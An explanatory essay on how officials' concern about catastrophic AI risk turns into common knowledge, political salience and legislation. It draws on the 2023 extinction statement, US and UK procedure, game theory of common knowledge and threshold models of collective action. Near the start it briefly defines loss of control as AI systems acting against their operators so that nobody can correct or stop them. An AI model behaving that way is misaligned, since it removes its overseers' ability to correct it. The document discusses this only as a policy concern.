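# How officials' awareness of AI risk becomes common knowledge, political salience and regulation

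## What has to happen between an official's private worry and a law

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, or that people permanently lose control of it. Since 2023 a growing number of officials have described this risk in public. An official here is anyone who holds public office or speaks for a government, such as a legislator, a minister, a head of government or a senior civil servant. But public statements have no legal force, and several steps lie between an official's worry and a law that restricts what AI developers may do. Political scientists and economists have studied most of these steps in other cases, such as unsafe drugs and cars, tobacco, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons.

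People disagree about whether governments should turn worries about AI into law. Some want binding rules on the most powerful AI systems soon. Others expect early rules to do harm, because legislators would be writing them for a technology that nobody yet understands well. Some observers doubt that officials' warnings change much.

The danger takes two main forms. In one, people use AI as a weapon or to build one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, included engineered bioweapons in a list of such routes to disaster that he gave reporters (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*). The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Discussion of it usually centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every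 mental task. Catastrophic risk does not include biased algorithms, fraud, lost jobs or the electricity that data centres use, though these are also political issues and compete with it for the same legislators' time.

### A sentence politicians could quote

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that Meta's leaders had not signed, and that the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Only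 a few of the prominent signatories were politicians, among them the US congressman Ted Lieu and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

The sentence contains no mechanism, probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all four could sign it, and a politician can repeat it without promising anything.

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) says that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared that concern. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted on the day of release, described the aim as moving extinction risk further inside the Overton window, the range of views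 that a person can express in politics without seeming extreme.

Politicians did quote the sentence. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read it word for word to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She then pressed for quick adoption of the AI Act, a broad law on AI that the Commission, which proposes EU laws, had already put forward.

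Six weeks later Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), read out the same words in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He accepted the claim but, unlike the other leader, who had asked for a law, he explained why he would wait. He said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He argued that leaders have a duty to take such warnings seriously when so many of the biggest developers give them themselves. He also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet, and that some experts think it will never materialise. Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", he said, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead he announced a government institute to test AI models.

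### Seven steps

It helps to split the path from worry to law into seven steps.

1. Private belief: an official comes to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Often nobody has put the case to the official at all, and some who have heard it find it weak.
2. Public statement: the official says so on the record. Fear of ridicule, or of a party leader's displeasure, can keep a worried official quiet for years.
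3. Common knowledge: officials learn that their colleagues share the worry, and that the colleagues know this about one another. Twenty legislators can each give a speech that the other nineteen never hear about.
4. Salience: people give the issue weight against other issues, which is separate from what they think about it. Voters may agree that AI is dangerous and still choose a candidate on rents and fuel prices.
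5. Agenda: the issue joins the short list that a legislature or government is seriously working on at a given time. A war or a budget deadline can use up the time, or the moment can come when nobody has a proposal ready.
6. Coalition: enough politicians and groups agree on a text to pass it and then defend it. Allies who all want "something done" tend to fall out over whom the rules should cover and who should enforce them.
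7. Law: the legislature passes the text and the government puts it into force. A veto can stop it at the last moment, and a court or an underfunded regulator can empty it afterwards.

Real cases do not always follow this order. Von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement. Law-making there was well under way before most voters gave AI much thought. The example is limited because fear of extinction did not prompt the law, whose aim she described as AI that develops in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way". But it shows that a government can start drafting without waiting for public alarm. Later steps can also prompt earlier ones. A bill gives a legislator something to make a speech about, and a committee hearing gives reporters something to cover.

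Progress on some steps doesn't guarantee progress on the rest. By mid-September 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Public warnings were plentiful too. Yet News From The States, in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), judged that talk of an existential threat was unlikely to move either Congress or President Trump before the November elections. The one measure with a plausible chance in that time dealt with AI's effect on household electricity bills, and the outlet called it "relatively toothless". So AI had come close to the agenda as a matter of utility costs rather than existential risk, which a count of speeches and bills would not have shown.

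### Agreeing, ranking and backing

Much confusion about where officials stand comes from failing to distinguish between agreeing with a claim when asked, ranking the issue as a priority, and backing specific legislative text.

Ellen Marsh, a hypothetical member of the US House of Representatives, represents a farming district. A reporter asks her whether advanced AI could threaten human survival. She has read about the risk and it troubles her, so she says yes. Her office's priorities for the year are, in order, crop insurance, a rural hospital that is about to close, and a bridge. AI is not on the list. A colleague then asks her to cosponsor a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release. She declines because she distrusts the agency that would run the tests and thinks the bill would favour the largest companies.

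Marsh has been honest throughout. A newspaper can truthfully report that one more member of Congress fears an AI catastrophe, and a campaign group can add her to its list of worried members, but the colleague counting votes for the testing bill still has to expect her to vote no.

Conversely, a member who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense might still vote for the same bill because it would also help against cyberattacks or because the party leadership asked. A count of worried officials can therefore overstate a bill's support or miss some of its supporters.

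Sunak's speech is a case of agreement without a text. In September 2026 a group of House Democrats went further. They asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess due to last until early November so that lawmakers could first pass AI safeguards. This was a case of ranking, because they proposed to spend the time on AI with an election weeks away. They insisted that Congress had to act but left the content of the safeguards open. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) quotes them as saying that "reasonable minds may disagree about precisely how Congress should regulate" the technology.

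In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians support the *Campaign Statement* of the advocacy group ControlAI. The statement repeats the 2023 claim about extinction but asks more of its supporters, because it also calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It is not draft legislation, though, and has no clauses, regulator or penalties. ControlAI has also prepared a full draft bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. The web page that presents the statement also appeals for a parliamentarian willing to introduce the bill.

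### The rules a bill has to get through

A few terms from legislative procedure come up repeatedly, most of them American.

A cosponsor is a legislator who formally adds their name to a colleague's bill. Sponsors often look for cosponsors to show how much support a bill has, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills*. Cosponsoring is stronger evidence of support than a speech because it attaches the legislator's name to a specific text, but it does not oblige the cosponsor to vote for the version that reaches the floor.

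That version may differ a good deal from the first one because of markup, which the U.S. Senate's *Glossary* defines as the process in which committees and subcommittees "debate, amend, and rewrite proposed legislation". Any willing member can introduce a bill, but committee time is scarce, so a markup is a fair sign that a bill has reached the agenda.

Most bills then need more than a simple majority in the Senate. A minority can block them by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, and ending debate, or cloture, normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. Senators no longer have to stand and talk for hours to filibuster and can simply object, Mesa (2026) writes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. Most bills can be filibustered at least twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research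 Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Budget bills on taxes and spending can pass with 51 votes, but strict limits on their contents make them poorly suited to measures like mandatory safety testing.

Mesa reports that Democrats won the Senate majority in November 2026 but will be four votes short of 60 in the new Congress, so an AI bill backed by every Democrat would need at least four Republican votes. A proposal by one senator from each party would let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority, but adopting it would take 67 votes.

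A bill that passes both chambers goes to the president, who can veto it by sending it back. Congress can override that veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Trump holds the veto power until January 2029. If Congress adjourns within the ten days the president has to sign a bill, he can also kill it by leaving it unsigned, which is called a pocket veto.

The pocket veto matters most at the end of a lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Some of the members voting then have lost their seats or are retiring. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the old Congress ends, and their sponsors have to start again. That deadline can push negotiators to settle a stalled deal or cause it to fail.

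Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has become one of the main things American politicians bargain over when they write AI bills. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

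A British government with a secure majority can usually pass its own bills, with no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote hurdle. MPs and peers who are not ministers have a much narrower route, the private member's bill. The House of Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays a session for these bills. Twenty MPs chosen by lottery get the best chance of using that time, while others may make a ten-minute speech for a bill or present one without debate. Friday speeches have no time limit, so an opponent can keep talking until the day's session ends. Cutting the speaker off takes the votes of 100 MPs, more than usually attend. According to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, MPs and peers introduced more than 2,500 of these bills between 2010 and 2024, and only 110 became law.

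Members keep introducing private members' bills partly because a bill that fails can still put pressure on ministers. In 2018 a single Conservative MP, Christopher Chope, objected to a bill against "upskirting" (photographing up a person's clothes without consent) and blocked it. The government then introduced its own bill.

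## Why many people knowing is not the same as common knowledge

Suppose a pollster privately tells each of the 100 US senators that 60 of them fear an AI catastrophe. Every senator now knows the figure, which makes it mutual knowledge. But each may wrongly think that the pollster told nobody else, and so expect colleagues to go on behaving as if the worry were rare.

*Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017), a survey of the philosophical debate, illustrates the gap with a classroom game from the philosopher Daniel Greco. Without talking, each student writes down the name of a US state. Everyone wins $10 if all the names match and the state is not the one they are in. Before the game, the professor announces that she grew up in Maine, so "Maine" becomes the obvious answer. In a second version, she whispers this to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else. The students know just as much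 about her childhood, but that knowledge no longer helps them coordinate. In a third version, she whispers to each student that she has told the whole class, but that only this student knows she has told everyone. Now everyone knows that everyone knows, but writing "Maine" is still risky.

An announcement can change what people do even when they already know its content. *Common Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives an old puzzle about a picnic at which two diners have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except their own. The cook says aloud that at least one person is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Both messy diners reach for a napkin at the second, because each has reasoned that if their own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces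 and wiped at the first ring. Everyone could already see a messy face before the cook spoke, but now they also knew that everyone had heard him say there was one.

### The formal definition

Take a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things might be, and treat a fact A as the set of worlds in which A is true. Write K₁(A) for the worlds in which person 1 knows A, K₂(A) for those in which person 2 does, and so on up to person n. "Everyone knows A" is then the overlap of all these sets:

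E(A) = K₁(A) ∩ K₂(A) ∩ … ∩ Kₙ(A)

Applying the same operator again gives E(E(A)), or E²(A): everyone knows that everyone knows A. Common knowledge is the overlap of the whole endless series:

C(A) = E(A) ∩ E²(A) ∩ E³(A) ∩ …

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis derived the endless series from a few conditions. There must be a public state of affairs, such as an announcement in a full room. Everyone must have reason to believe that it happened, and it must give everyone reason to believe that the others have that reason too. People must also be able to infer the fact in question from it, and must assume that the others reason as they do.

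In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically, in terms of which possible worlds each person can't tell apart. If I can't rule out that you missed an announcement, and if you had missed it you couldn't rule out that it was never made, then a chain of possibilities connects the real world to one in which there was no announcement. A fact is common knowledge when no chain of any length connects the real world to one in which the fact is false. This definition is so strict that a single senator who may have left the room early can be enough to prevent common knowledge.

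### Three worried legislators

Three legislators, all worried about AI, must each decide whether to back a bill. If all three back it, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one or two back it, those who did each lose 3, which represents attack ads, an annoyed party leader and the other penalties for going first. A legislator who stays silent gets 0.

If q is the chance that both colleagues join, backing the bill is worth 2q − 3(1 − q), or 5q − 3, on average, which is positive only if q is above 0.6. Each legislator thinks each colleague is 70% likely to join and treats the two as independent, so q is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and backing the bill is worth −0.55. None of the three backs it, although each would be better off if all three did.

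It may not help if an aide privately tells each legislator that both colleagues share the worry. The 70% was an estimate of what a colleague would do, which depends on what that colleague expects the others to do. A legislator who doesn't know that the aide told the others too has little reason to raise the estimate.

Suppose the three now stand together in public and promise to back the bill. If each then thinks each colleague is 90% likely to back it, q rises to 0.81 and backing is worth 1.05 on average. A weaker promise might raise the estimate to only 75% per colleague. Then q is 0.56 and backing still loses 0.19 on average. Backing breaks even at about 77.5% per colleague. Signing a general statement such as ControlAI's presumably moves the estimate less than promising to back specific clauses.

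Silence remains stable even after the joint promise, in the sense that a legislator who still expected the others to keep quiet would do best to keep quiet too. The statement makes backing the bill reasonable but doesn't force anyone to do it. Backing the bill also becomes riskier as the group grows. If a bill needs ten particular legislators, and each gives every colleague a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all nine others join is 39%. But the assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. If the two colleagues in the earlier example always move together, perhaps because both follow the same party leader, then q is 0.7 and backing the bill is the better choice even before anyone makes a statement.

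Whether willing people act also depends on who talks to whom. In a model by the political scientist Michael Chwe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, each of four people will act only if at least two others do, and they learn one another's conditions for acting only by talking. If they are arranged in a square, so that each talks to two neighbours, each knows of two others who are willing on the same terms. But those two neighbours don't talk to each other, so either might doubt the other and stay at home. As a result, nobody acts. If the same number of conversations instead connects three people to one another and the fourth to only one of them, the three act, because each knows that all three are willing and that the others know it too. By this logic, a small caucus whose members all talk to one another can act before a much larger set of sympathisers linked in pairs.

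### Why more confirmations may not help

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that confirming messages several times can completely fail to get two people close enough to common knowledge. In the version of his "electronic mail game" that Lederman presents, a coin toss selects one of two situations for the players, Rosa and Carl. Each can choose A, which always gives a payoff of 0, or B. In the bad situation, a player who chooses B loses 2 whatever the other does. In the good one, each player gains 1 if both choose B, but a player who chooses it alone loses 2.

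Only Rosa sees the coin. If the situation is good, her computer emails Carl's, his computer confirms automatically, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a small chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many emails their own computer sent.

Suppose each email fails 1% of the time, and Rosa's computer has sent one email and received no reply. Either her email failed or Carl's reply did. Her email is slightly more likely to have failed (50.25%), because Carl's reply could fail only if her email had arrived. If her email failed, Carl has heard nothing, thinks the situation is probably bad and chooses A. Choosing B would therefore give Rosa −2 in just over half of cases and at most 1 in the rest, an average of at most about −0.51, so she chooses A. Carl, having sent one reply and heard nothing back, faces the same odds about Rosa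 and also chooses A. Repeating this reasoning gives the same result for two emails, then three, and eventually seventeen. However many emails get through, both players choose A, as they would if nobody had sent any.

Rubinstein found this at odds with common sense, since most people would expect players with seventeen confirmations to choose B. But according to *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, the result extends from pairs to larger groups who meet in public but never all together. Much of a legislature's work happens in committees that meet this way.

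The result depends on strong assumptions. Rubinstein pointed out that players can coordinate on B if they know in advance that the exchange will stop after a set number of messages, as real exchanges do. Lederman suggests that the example may count against the assumption that players are certain of one another's perfect rationality, rather than show that coordination needs common knowledge.

Also in 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet offered a weaker condition than common knowledge, one that ordinary politics can meet. For a given probability p, an event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief when some p-evident event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, everyone also believes the fact with probability at least p. When p is just below 1, common p-belief is close to common knowledge, and lower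 values allow for people who missed the news.

Without the automatic confirmations in the email game, Rosa's computer would send one email and Carl's would send nothing back. Rosa would be 99% sure that he received it. If he plans to choose B when he receives it, choosing B gives her an average payoff of 0.97, so both can sensibly choose B. Monderer and Samet proved a general result of this kind. The players here need to be only two-thirds confident, and the three legislators need to be 60% confident. An official who wants colleagues to act together can therefore tolerate some doubt about whether everyone saw the press conference, as long as everyone thinks it very likely that the rest did.

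### Can anyone hold endless beliefs?

The oldest objection to common knowledge is that no human could have it, because the formal definition requires infinitely many levels of knowing what others know. Lederman cites memory tests in which people did little better than chance with reports of six nested attitudes ("she thinks that he thinks that she wants…").

Lewis answered that the levels describe what people have reason to believe, and nobody needs to think them through one by one. Lederman adds that holding infinitely many beliefs is easy. Someone who thinks that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus also believes that nobody has seen him exactly once, exactly twice, and so on for every number. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that the endless series is even easier to hold in mind than one that breaks off at the seventh level, since the person would then have to imagine a situation in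 which only the seventh level failed. Lederman doubts this argument, because people can leave infinitely many possibilities open without apparent effort.

Lederman has since made a stronger sceptical case, based on perception rather than mental capacity. In his example, Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 centimetres tall, and both can plainly see that it is taller than 100. But eyesight is approximate, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 centimetres tall to Bob, and if it does, then for all Bob knows, it looks 298 to her. This chain eventually reaches 100, so they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. The philosopher Daniel Immerman replied that people usually rule out many of the in-between cases from the start, which breaks the chain. Lederman thinks a lack of common knowledge wouldn't matter much, because people coordinate perfectly well without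 it.

The dispute is less of a problem for politics than it seems, because common p-belief is enough for the calculations above, and psychologists can test whether people treat public events differently from private ones.

In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested how people judge whether knowledge is common. In one study, 60 people read about two characters, Edward and Sally, and an event such as a car crash. The characters either saw the event in each other's presence, or one or both learned privately what the other knew. Readers then rated how certain they were that Edward held certain beliefs. When the event was public, the average rating was 87.7 out of 100 for a belief about the event itself and 72.5 for a belief six levels deep. The researchers also used a sentence with eighteen levels, which nobody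 could follow. In the public case, 63.3% of readers thought Edward would be justified in believing it, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew what the other had seen. In a second study, in which 57 people watched animated films, the figures were 89.5% for a public event and 17.5% for a private one.

The samples were small, and the stories were about spilled coffee, which is far from politics. Still, people seem to treat "we both saw it happen" as a distinct state, without reasoning through each level of who knows what the other knows. They also assumed shared knowledge when the stories gave no grounds for it, giving ratings of 30 to 36 even when each character had watched alone. Two of the three researchers made a version of this mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it. An official who has heard the same worry from many colleagues in private could easily make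 it too, and assume that those colleagues already know about one another's worries.

### What people do when they have it

The best-known experiments on coordination are in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker, 2014). Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports that the four studies involved 1,033 people in all. Online participants played a butcher or a baker in a market. Each could work alone for a safe income or make half of a hot dog, hoping the partner would make the other half. Working together paid more on some days than on others, and anyone who tried it when their partner did not earned nothing.

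The players learned the day's price in different ways. Some heard it privately from a messenger. Others also learned that their partner knew it, or that their partner knew that they knew it. The last group heard it over a public loudspeaker. About 10% of those with only private knowledge tried to coordinate, compared with just under half of those in the two middle groups and about 90% of those who heard the loudspeaker, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

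A 2019 replication with 247 participants found the same order but much smaller differences between conditions. FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, a record of replications, gives the shares as 39%, 43%, 55% and 70%. The replicators excluded another 345 people, more than half of those they had recruited, which makes these figures less certain. Together, the studies support the claim that publicity makes people more willing to take a joint risk. They are weaker evidence that common knowledge has an all-or-nothing effect, because in the replication nearly four in ten people tried to coordinate on private knowledge alone and three in ten held back after a public announcement.

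Long before these experiments, *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2003; first published 2001) used the idea to explain public ceremonies. People at a coronation or a rally learn little about the monarch or the cause, but they see that everyone else is watching. A circular arena helps because the spectators face one another. Chwe argued similarly that companies tend to advertise on the most popular programmes, even at a higher price per viewer, when people want their products partly because others will have them. Ursula von der Leyen's reading of the 2023 extinction statement to the European Parliament fits this account. The members could have found the statement online months earlier, but in the chamber each could see that the others were hearing it too.

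Steven Pinker, a psychologist and co-author of both sets of experiments, extended the argument to money, power and manners in the 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*. *From Game Theory to Gossip* is Pinker's summary of the book for general readers. The book's most useful addition for politics is its account of how people avoid common knowledge. They hint, use euphemisms and pretend not to notice, so that a fact can be obvious to everyone without anyone having to act on it. Earlier experiments that De Freitas and colleagues cite support this. People credit two speakers with more layers of shared knowledge when one blurts something out than when one strongly implies it. A minister who talks of "challenges from the most advanced systems" can thus signal worry to those who already share it and deny having said anything alarming.

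### Which official acts create common knowledge

Official acts differ in who learns something together and in how precise that something is.

| Act | What becomes common knowledge | What people may still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | What the briefer told the official, between the two of them | Whether any colleague heard the same |
| Closed meeting | What each person said, among those in the room | What people outside know about it |
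| Open hearing | Which members raised the issue, among those who followed it | How many colleagues followed it |
| Joint statement | That these people endorse these words | Whether they would back a particular bill |
| Recorded vote | How each member voted on one text | Why they voted that way |

This order is approximate. For a dozen legislators planning a bill, a closed meeting can do more than an open hearing, because each of them can see who is there and ask the others for a promise. A hearing can reach far more people, but only if they pay attention.

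On 25 June 2025, the US House committee on competition with China's Communist Party held a public hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people) collected the members' remarks. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until "we know it's safe". Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, asked whether loss of control by any country could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Johnson's remark is unusual because he was talking about his colleagues' beliefs in front of them.

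Even so, someone who only skimmed the hearing might have missed all this. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that most of the talk was about beating China. Tokuda asked two questions on other subjects before raising superintelligence, and left no time for an answer.

The House roundtable of 16 April 2026 shows how little openness can achieve by itself. *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), from Rep. Eric Burlison's office, invited the public and promised a livestream, though *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story reposted by Rep. Dave Min's office, makes the event sound closed. Burlison, one of the two Republican chairmen, called it an "informal discussion" and presented the subject as a contest with China in remarks that the House Oversight Committee published as *Burlison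 Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026).

Newsday reported that the conversation at a congressional roundtable turned to the dangers of AI. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but still urged the government to fund safety research seriously. Meanwhile, other members of Congress were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and homeland security funding. Those at the roundtable could learn a good deal about one another's fears. Colleagues in those debates could have watched the stream, but nobody at the roundtable had much reason to assume they had.

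Publicity can also spread discouraging expectations. At the same meeting, Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he didn't "have faith in this institution" to put sensible guardrails in place. A legislator who takes that seriously should expect fewer colleagues to join a bill, even if his remark confirms that Frost is worried.

Between governments the wording matters even more, because no parliament or court can settle what the parties meant. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to *The AI arms race has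 a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), China's account was that the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". That phrase covers all AI and doesn't mention military decisions. Even if the two presidents understand each other perfectly, an American officer who wanted to hold a Chinese counterpart to the promise about military decisions would have no shared text to point to.

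## Why officials keep quiet, and how silence ends

Officials who fear an AI catastrophe may keep quiet to avoid ridicule or trouble with their party. If many do, each rarely hears anyone else raise the subject and may conclude that few others are worried.

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification, which he defined in a 1995 book as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). People do this because of social pressure, and it can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view that each of them thinks is rare. Pluralistic ignorance can also arise without dishonesty, if the subject never comes up.

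One of Kuran's examples is the Soviet Writers' Union, which voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak for writing *Doctor Zhivago*, though its members widely admired both him and the novel. According to *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's review of the book in The New Republic, Kuran argued that communist states lacked the resources to terrorise everyone into such acts, and that people conformed largely because of what they believed others thought. Politicians in a democracy face much milder penalties, but they depend on their reputations more than most people do.

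### Reputation against honesty

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, treated the decision to speak as a trade-off between reputation and integrity. His model is about revolutions, but it carries over to a legislature. Let x stand for how worried an official privately is about AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (extremely). The official can either repeat the reassuring official line or publicly warn of the danger, and expects a share S of colleagues to warn. The two choices are worth:

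Reassuring: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Warning: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F give the reputational reward for each position, which grows with the share of colleagues who take it. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as an official's public position gets closer to their private one.

In the simplest case, each function equals the number in its brackets, and warning is the better choice when S is greater than 1 − x. An official with a worry of 0.8 will speak out if they expect more than 20% of colleagues to do so, while one with a worry of 0.6 must expect more than 40%. If honesty matters half as much to both officials, these thresholds rise to 35% and 45%. So officials can go from silence to warning because they expect more colleagues to speak out, even if they are no more worried than before.

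Kuran left out any effect that speaking might have on policy, since one citizen among millions has almost no influence. This assumption fits a committee chair badly, because a chair who thinks a warning could lead to a hearing has an extra reason to give it.

The theory also implies that sudden changes in public opinion are hard to foresee. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. But a theory that predicts surprises is hard to test in advance. Anyone can claim that most members of a silent legislature are privately worried, and their silence isn't evidence either way.

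Sunstein also questioned whether the private view is always the real one. People sometimes say in public what they believe on reflection and keep their cruder impulses to themselves. An official might feel dread after a vivid briefing on AI and still judge, a week later, that the case is too speculative to repeat. Pressure can also change private views, so an official who has kept quiet about a worry for ten years may no longer have it. Kuran argued that people who find it uncomfortable to disagree with everyone around them may change their beliefs to match, and that ideas nobody voices can eventually disappear.

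### A difference of one person

People differ in how many others must act before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number or share a person's threshold. In the simple version of Kuran's model, the threshold is 1 − x.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter, and the riot would end there.

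The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter noted that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Similarly, two legislatures whose members have almost identical private opinions about AI could behave in opposite ways. It would be wrong to infer from their behaviour that one was alarmed and the other complacent.

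The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of people who have acted by step t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops where F(r) = r. The evenly spaced thresholds may look contrived, but Granovetter found similar jumps with a bell curve. With 100 people and an average threshold of 25, the number who end up acting depends on how widely the thresholds vary. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the total creeps up to about six people. Just beyond that point it leaps to nearly 100. More variety helps in this case because it supplies a few people who are willing to go early.

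Chance matters as well. If 100 people come at random from a large population with evenly spaced thresholds, there is a 37% probability that nobody in the group has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts a riot. There is a further 14% probability that exactly one person starts and nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins in. More than half of such groups therefore produce one rioter or none. An election that replaces a handful of legislators could similarly change who speaks up about AI, even if average opinion stays the same.

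Friendship can also change the result. Suppose a legislator will speak once half of the other members have, and 48 out of 100 have done so. If 20 of those 100 are friends, 15 of whom have spoken, and the legislator counts each friend twice, the share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the legislator speaks.

Real people behave less mechanically than this, which may make the group's outcome easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour made the outcome less sensitive to tiny changes in the group. For example, someone with a threshold of 2 might act early on a whim and fill the gap that would otherwise have stopped the riot. Large cascades still seem uncommon. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer simulation of Kuran's theory in which cascades were rare but sweeping, and argues that their likelihood depends partly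 on how much people know about what others are doing.

### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

East Germany in 1989 is a well-documented case of public silence breaking. After soldiers and police crushed a revolt of about 500,000 people in 1953, the country saw no mass demonstrations for 36 years. Then, on 25 September 1989, some 5,000 people pushed past police in Leipzig to reach the city's ring road. About 20,000 came the following Monday, according to *WE are the People!*, a local history of the protests, and around 70,000 came on 9 October (Kudascheff 2014, *A milestone for freedom*). The crowd grew to 120,000 on 16 October (European History Online, *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989*) and an estimated 250,000 on 23 October (German History in Documents and Images, *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*). Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall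 fell three days later.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations held between 1989 and 1991. In Granovetter's model, people join a crowd when it is big enough for them. Lohmann argued that each march also revealed hidden information about how bad the regime was, and that the regime could not survive once that information was public. The marches then dwindled because they had less left to reveal.

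On this view, the political effect of turnout depends on how far it exceeds expectations. Moderates who turn out have more effect than known radicals, who would have come anyway. By the same reasoning, a warning about AI from a legislator who usually defends technology companies should affect colleagues more than another warning from a regular critic of the industry.

Many people took the risk even though one more marcher could hardly matter. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues thought that the marchers overestimated their own influence, and supported this with a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, replied that the survey took place in late 1990, when everyone knew the protests had worked, so people who had helped to bring down the government were bound to remember feeling influential.

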